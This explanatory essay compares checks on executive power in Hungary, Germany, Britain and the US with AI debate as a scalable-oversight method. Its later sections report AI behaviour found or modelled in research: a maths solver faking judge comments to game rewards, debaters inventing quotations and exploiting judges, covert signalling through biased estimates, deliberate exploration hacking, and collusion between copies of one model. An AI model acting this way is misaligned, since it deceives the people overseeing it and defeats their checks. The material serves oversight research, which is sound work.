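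In April 2026 Tisza, a new party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, and Fidesz fell to 52. The result supports Madison's view that dependence on the people is the primary control on government, because voters checked Fidesz when the courts and parliament had not, although it took them 16 years.

Tisza won 71% of the seats with 53% of the party-list vote, because Fidesz had written an election law that favours the largest party. A proportional system would have given it about 106 seats, well short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution.

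Magyar's government used that power quickly. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office. *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, explains that the limit counts past service and so prevents Orbán from returning to the post. In July parliament passed a much broader amendment with 139 votes, while Fidesz stayed away.

Parts of the July amendment strengthened the courts. The Constitutional Court regained its power to review budget laws, according to iDNES.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta*. Digi24's *Jocuri de culise* adds that Constitutional Court judges can again elect the court's president, and that ordinary judges gained more influence over who leads the judiciary.

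The amendment also ended the term of Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had elected in 2024. It made Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, which forced out the court's president, Péter Polt, and three colleagues. Parliament then elected Baka as the country's president. He said that under Orbán "one party captured the state", as The Irish Times' *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president* (2026) reports, but he also warned the new majority against revenge.

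Human Rights Watch thought the government had a mandate to reverse the damage but objected to its methods. The government allowed five days for public comment, and it amended the constitution to remove Sulyok when it could have tried to impeach him before the Constitutional Court. The new retirement age also resembled the one Fidesz had used in 2011. Another clause limits members of parliament to 12 years. Digi24 reports that Gergely Gulyás, Fidesz's leader in parliament, warned that this would bar more than half of the current opposition from standing again.

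The government argues that it had to act urgently, and it promises wider consultation on a new constitution. It has a reasonable case, since an impeachment would have gone before judges whom Fidesz had chosen. It has also restored powers to the Constitutional Court that could be used against the government, which Fidesz never did. But the next party to win two-thirds of the seats can follow the same procedure for worse purposes.

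### What cross-national scores can show

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts in each country how far the legislature questions and investigates the executive. It also asks how independent judges are and whether the executive obeys them. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares scores for 2015 and 2025. Legislative constraints on the executive weakened in 21 countries and strengthened in four. The rule of law, a broader measure that includes judicial independence and compliance with rulings, worsened in 22 and improved in seven. The report counts a change only if it is at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the two years' confidence intervals don't overlap.

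Of the 44 countries that V-Dem considers to be moving towards autocracy, media censorship grew in 32 and repression of civil society organisations in 30, while legislative investigations weakened in 20. Legislative investigations may have weakened in fewer countries because many of these governments already controlled the legislature and had little to fear from it. In El Salvador, for example, a Congress run by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the Supreme Court's judges, and he then won a second term despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election. Kuwait's ruler, who had no such majority, suspended the National Assembly in 2024.

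The US score for legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. Congress had lost none of its constitutional powers, so the fall must mainly reflect how its members used them. Unified government alone can't explain the fall, because Democrats and Republicans had each held it many times in that century without so low a score.

These figures summarise expert opinion. V-Dem combines judgements from thousands of people and recalculates the scores for every year when it adds new data, so past scores can change. Its classifications are uncertain near the boundaries. It counts 87 democracies but says the true number could be between 74 and 95. Months before Orbán lost an election, it classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country whose elections fall short of being free and fair.

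The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned such scores in "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024). They found little global decline in more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that simple counts miss subtler damage. Experts who follow the same news can make similar errors, in which case their agreement makes the scores look more reliable than they are. Some may also give a legislature a lower score because the president's party controls it. The scores are therefore better evidence that checks have weakened than that party control weakened them.

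### Inquiries a majority cannot refuse

Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to open an inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one. The sociologist Max Weber had argued for a minority right of this kind during the First World War, because a majority has little wish to investigate ministers it supports. The rule gives the decision to people who already gain from exposing the government, rather than trying to change what members want.

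After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing, three opposition parties forced a parliamentary inquiry into how regulators had failed to notice. The inquiry committee questioned Chancellor Angela Merkel and her finance minister, Olaf Scholz, a few months before a national election. The head of the body that supervises auditors lost his job after admitting to the committee that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was examining the company's auditor.

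The opposition cannot use this right when it is too small or too divided. From 2013 to 2017 the governing coalition held about 80% of the seats, which left the opposition with 127 members when it needed 158. The coalition temporarily lowered the threshold to 120, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the constitution did not require it to do so. After the 2025 election the opposition had about 300 of 630 seats, nearly twice the number required. But the far-right AfD had 152 and the Greens and the Left had 149 between them, so neither side could reach 158 alone. The other parties refuse to cooperate with the AfD.

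Britain gives an opposition member the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments spend money. When the governing side has a majority in the House of Commons, it also holds most of the committee's seats. But the chair leads the hearings and strongly influences what the committee investigates, and a politician can build a national reputation by uncovering waste in the other party's government.

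The committee also gets much of its evidence from the National Audit Office, which inspects departments' accounts. Ministers can't dismiss the head of the office, who serves a single ten-year term. The committee asks whether a policy gave value for money, not whether it was a good idea, which makes it easier for members of different parties to agree. In 2021, under a Labour chair but with a Conservative majority, it found no clear evidence that the government's coronavirus test-and-trace programme, with a budget of £37 billion over two years, had made a measurable difference.

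Both rules make it harder to hide an abuse, but neither lets the opposition stop one. The majority on a German inquiry committee can write a conclusion that excuses the government, although the minority can publish its own. British ministers can reject the Public Accounts Committee's advice. Voters, prosecutors or embarrassed colleagues have to act on what comes out.

### Appointments that need opposition votes

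A supermajority rule lets the opposition block an appointment. In a legislature of 100 members that elects judges by two-thirds, a governing party with 55 seats needs 12 votes from other parties, so it has a reason to propose someone they can accept. A party with 67 seats can elect judges alone, so the rule stops protecting the opposition when one party is strongest.

The two-thirds rule can then protect what that party did. If the party fills the courts with loyal judges on 12-year terms and later loses, a new government with 55 seats will need its votes to replace anyone whose post requires two-thirds. Hungary went through several of these stages. Fidesz appointed judges alone after 2010, but by-election defeats in 2015 cost it the supermajority. The next year it had to make a deal with LMP, a small opposition party, to elect four Constitutional Court judges. It regained two-thirds in 2018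 and no longer needed partners.

Germany also elects its constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority, with each chamber of parliament choosing half. In December 2024, with Hungary's experience in mind, the main parties wrote the court's size and its judges' 12-year terms into the constitution, so that a simple majority can't change them. They left the two-thirds requirement in ordinary law, which a simple majority can still repeal. Bare majorities in the US Senate had already abolished a similar protection, the minority's power to block nominees.

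The British rule about the committee chair is just as vulnerable to change, because it is in the House of Commons' own standing orders. Governments probably keep it because they expect to be in opposition again and will want the chair themselves, a reason that doesn't apply to a party that expects to stay in power permanently.

### Inspectors general

The US has no general rule that lets the minority party open an official inquiry. Instead, it has watchdogs inside the executive. The Washington Times (2025) traces the idea to Watergate, when Congress decided it wanted independent auditors in the departments. A 1978 law created inspectors general, who look for waste, fraud and abuse and report to both Congress and the head of their department.

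This arrangement avoids some of the problems that make Congress a weak overseer. An inspector general doesn't need to assemble a majority, has a trained staff with access to internal records, and makes a career of finding what went wrong. Members of the minority party can't issue subpoenas, but they can use the published reports to question officials.

But presidents appoint inspectors general and can dismiss them. Ronald Reagan removed all of them when he became president in 1981, though he later rehired some. Barack Obama removed Gerald Walpin, who investigated national service programmes, in 2009, citing a loss of confidence. After Donald Trump gave the same reason for dismissals in 2020, Congress tightened the law. As Law & Crime reports, a 2022 amendment requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons".

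Trump did neither when he dismissed inspectors general on 24 January 2025, four days into his second term. He dismissed 17, including all but two of those in cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Each received the same two-sentence email, which mentioned only "changing priorities". The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for the missing reasons, but Congress did not force him to supply them.

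Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* follows their case. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could then have sent Congress the proper notice and removed them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that losing those 30 days "is not irreparable harm". By then Trump had begun nominating successors, including a former Republican congressman for the Labor Department.

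Reyes postponed the remaining questions, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. That decision let presidents dismiss members of most independent commissions at will. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Even if the inspectors general win, they may get money but not their jobs back.

Inspectors general therefore had the means and often the motive to expose abuses, but lacked independence. Congress had relied on a requirement that presidents explain a dismissal to deter them, but that works only if somebody punishes a president who doesn't explain. Under unified government, Congress seldom will. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, is better protected because its head serves a 15-year term and the president can't end it alone. The office can publish findings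 of illegal conduct, but it depends on Congress or the courts to act on them.

### What these rules cost

The harm these protections can do depends mainly on whether the opposition can only investigate or can also block. An inquiry takes up ministers' time and may pursue a trivial scandal, but the government can still govern. A minority that can block appointments can disable a public body even if it lacks the votes to abolish it. In 2011, for example, 44 Republican senators pledged to reject anyone Obama nominated as director of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau unless Congress weakened the agency. Its first director wasn't confirmed until 2013.

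Germany had a milder version in July 2025, when the Bundestag postponed the election of three constitutional judges because many Christian Democrats would not support a nominee of their coalition partner. The coalition's 328 members and the 85 Greens together fell seven short of two-thirds of all members, so party leaders could lose few votes. The Bundestag elected three judges that September, after the disputed nominee withdrew. The 2024 reform limits such delays by letting the other chamber fill a seat that stays vacant too long.

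Deadlock can become dangerous when a president and a legislature both claim to represent the people. The political scientist Juan Linz argued in "The Perils of Presidentialism" (1990) that no democratic principle can settle such a dispute, since voters elected both. Fixed terms make the deadlock worse because neither side can easily remove the other, and a frustrated president or general may try to end it by force. Linz preferred parliamentary systems, where a government that loses its majority falls. He thought the US had avoided the danger partly because its parties were loose enough for presidents to bargain with individual members of Congress. Polarization has since made such bargaining harder.

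South Korea in 2024 looks like the crisis Linz feared. In his martial law speech, Yoon complained that the opposition had tried to impeach 22 officials since he took office and had cut essential spending. The Constitutional Court ruled that none of this justified martial law. The opposition majority protected the country from Yoon, but it had also helped create the deadlock he used as his excuse.

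The statistical evidence for Linz's argument is disputed. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 presidential democracies could expect to last little more than 20 years, compared with about 70 for parliamentary ones. José Antonio Cheibub argued in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) that presidential systems failed more often because more of them had followed military dictatorships. Hungary shows the opposite risk, since under its parliamentary system Orbán faced no deadlock that could slow him down.

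Blocking powers also weaken elections as a control on government. Voters can't easily tell whether a government failed because its policies were bad or because its opponents stopped them. They may also vote a party out and find that its appointees still run the courts and the prosecution service. If Tisza had won 120 seats, a clear majority, it could have passed ordinary laws but could not have amended the constitution to remove Sulyok or Polt. A right to investigate, such as Germany's, interferes much less with the voters' choice, because the government still makes the decisions and has to answer for them.

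## Debate between AI systems as a form of oversight

Voters often have to judge officials who know far more than they do about what the government is doing. People who train AI systems face a similar problem once a system is better than they are at the work they want to check. One proposed solution is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a weaker judge, which can be a person or another AI model. Training rewards the system that wins.

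### Why capable systems are hard to supervise

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries many responses, a supervisor scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how supervising becomes more difficult as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are too hard to demonstrate, but a person can still recognise success. In the hardest cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice.

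Training can reward answers that only look right, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems while a weaker model scored its solutions. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

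Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. Debate does this by adding a second capable system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes, much like the paid advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, which Irving and colleagues proposed, a debate has five steps.

1. Both systems receive the same question.
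2. Each system gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The debate judge reads everything and decides which system gave the most useful true information.
5. The winner gets the reward, and one system's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali was better than Alaska.

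Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, two systems trained against each other should learn that honesty wins. Developers could then use the trained system's answers without holding a debate each time. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

### Narrowing a long argument to one step

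Debate can save the judge a great deal of work because the debaters examine only the part of an argument they disagree about. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the half he picked until one number is left.

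| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 51 |

The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each step, and then that 51 is 3 × 17. Since 51 is therefore not prime, Alice loses. The judge never needs to know how many primes there are below 64. A range of a million numbers would take only about 20 steps, because each step halves the range.

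Arguments in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice writes a large piece of software and Bob reviews it. Bob claims that one function gives the wrong result. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code). Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the software.

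### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also estimated how far debate could, in theory, expand the range of problems a judge can decide. Their judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. On its own, the judge can solve only problems that are easy in this sense. If one AI system proposes an answer with evidence, the judge can also decide problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku.

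Debate lets the judge settle much harder problems. Alice wins if she can make a statement that leaves her a winning response to whatever Bob replies, and so on to the end. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

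The proof assumes optimal play, in which each debater always finds the best possible statement. This may take an impossible amount of computation. In the example with prime numbers, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error, and he might not be able to work that out if the range is huge. The proof also assumes the judge makes no mistakes on the final step. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

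"AI safety via debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a judge that saw only a few pixels of each. When two competing agents chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them, so they had fewer ways to mislead than debaters who make claims in words.

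### Arguments too long to refute

A dishonest debater can win by making a false argument that is too hard to refute. Suppose Alice presents a case with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and checking any step takes a week of computation. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false, and Alice may not know either. He can challenge only one step, so if he picks at random, he will miss the flaw 999 times out of 1,000.

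The researcher Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in debate experiments. Letting Bob win whenever he insists the argument must have a flaw somewhere would not solve it, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out their reasoning in full. Bob can then find a false step with not much more work than solving the task honestly would take, and he can win even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is, so a person might need to read only a few sentences of a long contract.

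This protocol works only if the systems can put all their reasoning into words that a person with enough time could check. In the software example, Alice would have to explain in advance why every part of her code works. She would lose the main advantage of the original game, in which debaters explain only what is in dispute.

### Asking for probabilities

The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the debate short by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, and Alice must pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing from hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it herself. Bob can, with effort comparable to Alice's, produce probabilities that she can't fault.

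Bob can also defeat some true arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires all 100 of her smaller claims to be true. If each has a 99% chance of being true and the chances are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). The protocol works for true claims only if Alice can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when these probabilities change slightly. If she can't, the protocol rejects the claim, which is safe but may discard a correct answer.

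The guarantee against false claims has two other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the system can still be dishonest about a small share of them. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob finds the best reply. Bob's winning strategy may therefore depend on Alice's in complicated ways. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

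The same three researchers worked with Brown-Cohen on a new protocol in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with two debaters, Alice and Bob, in which Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose one of her smaller claims to debate further.

For example, suppose people agree to accept a statistical method if most of 90 published papers support it. Alice says that 60 do. If the true number is 45 or fewer, at least 15 of her 60 claims are false. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at random, so ten independent tries would expose her about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If Alice instead claimed only 46 supporting papers, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 46. The protocol allows him to reject such a fragile argument.

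The work grows quickly when each paper's support depends on further claims. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing correctly at each of three levels, he finds the flaw in one debate out of 64 on average, and needs about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of finding it. But if there are 90 claims at every level, checking everything would require judging 729,000 final claims.

Under the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Their protocol still covers only problems with stable arguments. They also prove that no protocol could do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only the answers people give. Further progress would require assumptions about how people reach their judgements.

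### What a winning argument can leave behind

Even a debate that produces the right verdict can influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually choose among several winning arguments. A system defending a correct economic forecast, for example, might pick true supporting facts that also make one political party look bad.

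Holland and colleagues study this in a version of the doubly-efficient protocol in which Alice reports a probability at each step. Suppose the rules tolerate errors of one percentage point. Alice could raise every estimate by half a point to signal one thing, or lower them all by the same amount to signal another. No single report would break the rules, but the total information she conveys could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent bias across several rounds would limit this particular method, but would give the judge more work. Their result comes from a mathematical model, so it doesn't show that current AI systems do this.

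### Weak AI judges and stronger debaters

Two papers from 2024 shaped the later experiments. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Later that year, Zachary Kenton led a study in which the judge could see the same material as the debaters, and debate helped less. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the early gains came from showing judges evidence they lacked rather than helping them reason.

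Elasky and colleagues therefore let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approved every answer would do badly.

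The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the answer for itself in cases where its verdict was right.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
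| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. This reduction is especially valuable in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it.

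In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, five pairs can't show which matters more. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of argument added almost nothing.

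### Training by debate

Better scores are useful only if training on them produces better systems. To test this, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train the maths solver that had learned to impersonate the judge. One model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. The weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

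At its best, the debate-trained solver got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% for a solver trained without a critic. A third solver, which learned from the correct answers, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Without a critic, accuracy collapsed as training continued, but with one it stayed close to its peak. Developers usually have no answer key for deciding when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the extra two points.

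When Bob's critiques had no length limit, they grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers restored the balance with a limit of up to 150 words, although this could stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will lead the players to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them.

Rewards also overrode instructions. In some runs the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he lost reward by doing so and had almost stopped by the end of training. In other runs they told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to solve the problems correctly because that was an easier way to win. This is encouraging, but the test was mild, since an instruction is probably easier to override than a goal learned in earlier training.

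When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found little benefit from them when scoring finished answers. Kenton and colleagues also note that when another team worked on easier maths problems, accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

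### People and AI models as judges

People may benefit from debate more than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on science and technology topics that few non-experts know well. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs about the topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement. In the main experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

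Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant but modest gain. In a separate group that heard from only one AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Based on the percentages, 92 people judged the debates, and the number with the right answer rose from 38 to 53. Their accuracy before the debate was below the 50% expected from guessing, and with a group this small, 57.6% is not clearly above 50%.

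Combining several participants' answers, with each vote weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not raise it further.

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge debates between the same debaters. The table shows results for models that were not told beforehand what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
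|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. The comparison with people is uneven because most of the models already had the right answers and had little room to improve. The researchers therefore also told models to start from either correct or mistaken beliefs, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but made no significant difference to the other three large commercial models. A model told to believe something may not behave like a person who believes it.

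### Cooperation instead of debate

If a weak judge can't follow the arguments, the two systems might do better by resolving the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sets of expert-level questions, using cases in which two models gave different answers and at least one was right. In each round, the models identified the specific point that divided them, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The models stopped when they agreed or reached a limit, and a judge then gave the final answer.

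Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate, in which neither model could change its answer. The debate result is about what a judge would get by choosing between the two answers at random. Cooperation helps mainly because the judge has less to decide. If judges accept any answer the models agree on, then

judge's accuracy = *A* + *D* × *q*

where *A* is the share of cases in which the models agree on the right answer, *D* is the share in which they still disagree, and *q* is the judge's chance of resolving a disagreement correctly. Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 55% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 25% and still disagree in 20%. A judge who guesses in the last group will be right 65% of the time. If the models agree on the right answer in only 35% of cases and on a wrong one in 45%, the judge does worse than a coin toss, at 45%.

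The method therefore depends on the more accurate model persuading the other. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow instructions and reason in good faith, and note that either method would be vulnerable to a dishonest model. Their results show that debate can waste the knowledge of honest systems, but not how to supervise a system that tries to mislead the judge, which is the harder problem debate was meant to address.

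### What a safety case would still need

In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch covers an AI system that helps a company with its own AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions, and another runs experiments in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets. The company would have to defend four main claims.

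1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. When they play those strategies, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. That share won't grow while the system is in use.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

UK AISI does not think a company could make a strong case of this kind yet. The first claim fails if a system deliberately avoids trying some strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and says nobody knows how to rule it out reliably. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Bob can't reduce her reward much, she probably wasn't avoiding good strategies.

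Signs that training has levelled off don't show that accuracy is as high as it could be. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both debaters seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, while accuracy was still below what the answer key had made possible.

The second claim depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. UK AISI planned to use prover-estimator debate, which handles only stable arguments. The October 2026 protocol offers a stronger guarantee but also works only for stable arguments. Developers would also need evidence that real research questions have stable arguments and that AI systems can find them.

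The third claim depends on continuing to train the system by debate while it is in use, because a system that behaved well in training might behave differently afterwards. The fourth limits the method to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. UK AISI argues that the offline data centre could be such a setting if it is secure and the system is not vastly more capable than people. This reasoning would not cover a system that could cause a disaster with one bad decision.

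Debate also requires people to answer the final, narrow questions correctly often enough. UK AISI left out questions that involve value judgements, partly because it expects people to have fewer systematic biases about technical ones. Developers usually can't afford to have people judge every debate, so the sketch uses an AI model that imitates human judges. Developers would have to show that the people judge well and that the model imitates them accurately, even on arguments that a more capable system has designed to win.

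## Which conditions AI debate shares with separated powers

One body can check another as Madison described only if five conditions hold: means, motive, conflicting interests, independence and a public able to judge. AI debate can supply a motive more directly than a constitution can, because developers choose what they reward. But it gives the debaters much weaker means, and they may be copies of one model, in which case their interests may not conflict and they may not be independent.

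### Persuasion without a veto

Of the four kinds of check in American government (blocking, exposing, punishing and reversing), a debater has only exposing. A president can veto a bill without convincing anyone, but a debater who finds a flaw in an opponent's answer has to convince the judge of it, or the answer stands.

Alice loses reward when a verdict goes against her, and training then makes similar answers rarer, which protects people from bad answers later. Under the original design, developers can stop holding debates once training ends, and then nothing stops a bad answer from reaching the person who asked for it. For systems that take actions, Irving and colleagues call for one debate per action, but again only in training. A developer could keep the debates going and refuse to carry out any action that lost. This would amount to a veto held by the developer rather than by Bob.

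Unlike any branch of the US government, the company developing an AI system can write the rules of the debate, train both sides, choose the judge and ignore the verdict. Debate therefore doesn't check the company, though it may help the company check its AI system.

Bob's motive is simpler than a legislator's. He receives the whole reward for winning, so he has no collective action problem, and his reward doesn't depend on what voters notice. But reward can reinforce only the strategies a system tries, so exploration hacking, in which a system deliberately avoids some strategies, is a serious threat to debate. In the UK AISI paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues think exploration hacking is easier to define than scheming, but they expect that ruling it out will require new ways of examining a model's internal workings. *Scaling Laws For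 Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how debate results change as models become more capable, but it assumed that both debaters would faithfully act as opponents and set aside their incentives.

### Two copies and two co-partisans

In the budget example, the executive and the legislature could both gain by colluding to take money from the public. A debate has a fixed total reward, so no bargain can make both debaters better off. Irving and colleagues argue that repeating the debate doesn't change this, because remembering past debates gives neither side a better strategy than treating each debate separately.

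Brown-Cohen and colleagues require every equilibrium of such a game to lead Alice to correct answers on almost all questions. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own strategy. A protocol therefore fails if Alice is usually wrong in even one equilibrium.

Two copies of one model can still be rivals. Irving and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself. Its copies had no reason to lose on purpose, because training rewarded only winning.

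Debaters that are copies of the same model become a problem if they share a goal outside the game. Their interests are then no longer zero-sum, even though the reward is. Suppose Alice gives a false answer that both debaters want people to believe, and each values that outcome at *g*. If Bob says nothing, the judge splits the reward and each debater gets 0.5 + *g*. If Bob exposes the answer, he gets 1. So he does better by staying silent if *g* is more than 0.5.

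Bob's position then resembles that of a legislator whose party holds the presidency. Like members of the same party, two copies might not need a secret agreement to cooperate, since each could expect the other to behave as it does. Copies could be even more loyal than party members. Members of Congress sometimes desert an unpopular president because they face different voters, and identical systems may have no such differences.

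Training works against this loyalty in a way that no constitution does. Each time Bob exposes Alice, he gets a reward and becomes more likely to do it again, whatever else he values, so the pact lasts only if he almost never tries. Debate therefore most resembles unified government when a system acquired its outside goal before debate training and can avoid the behaviour that training would reinforce. The resemblance also grows once training stops, because Bob is no longer rewarded for exposing Alice.

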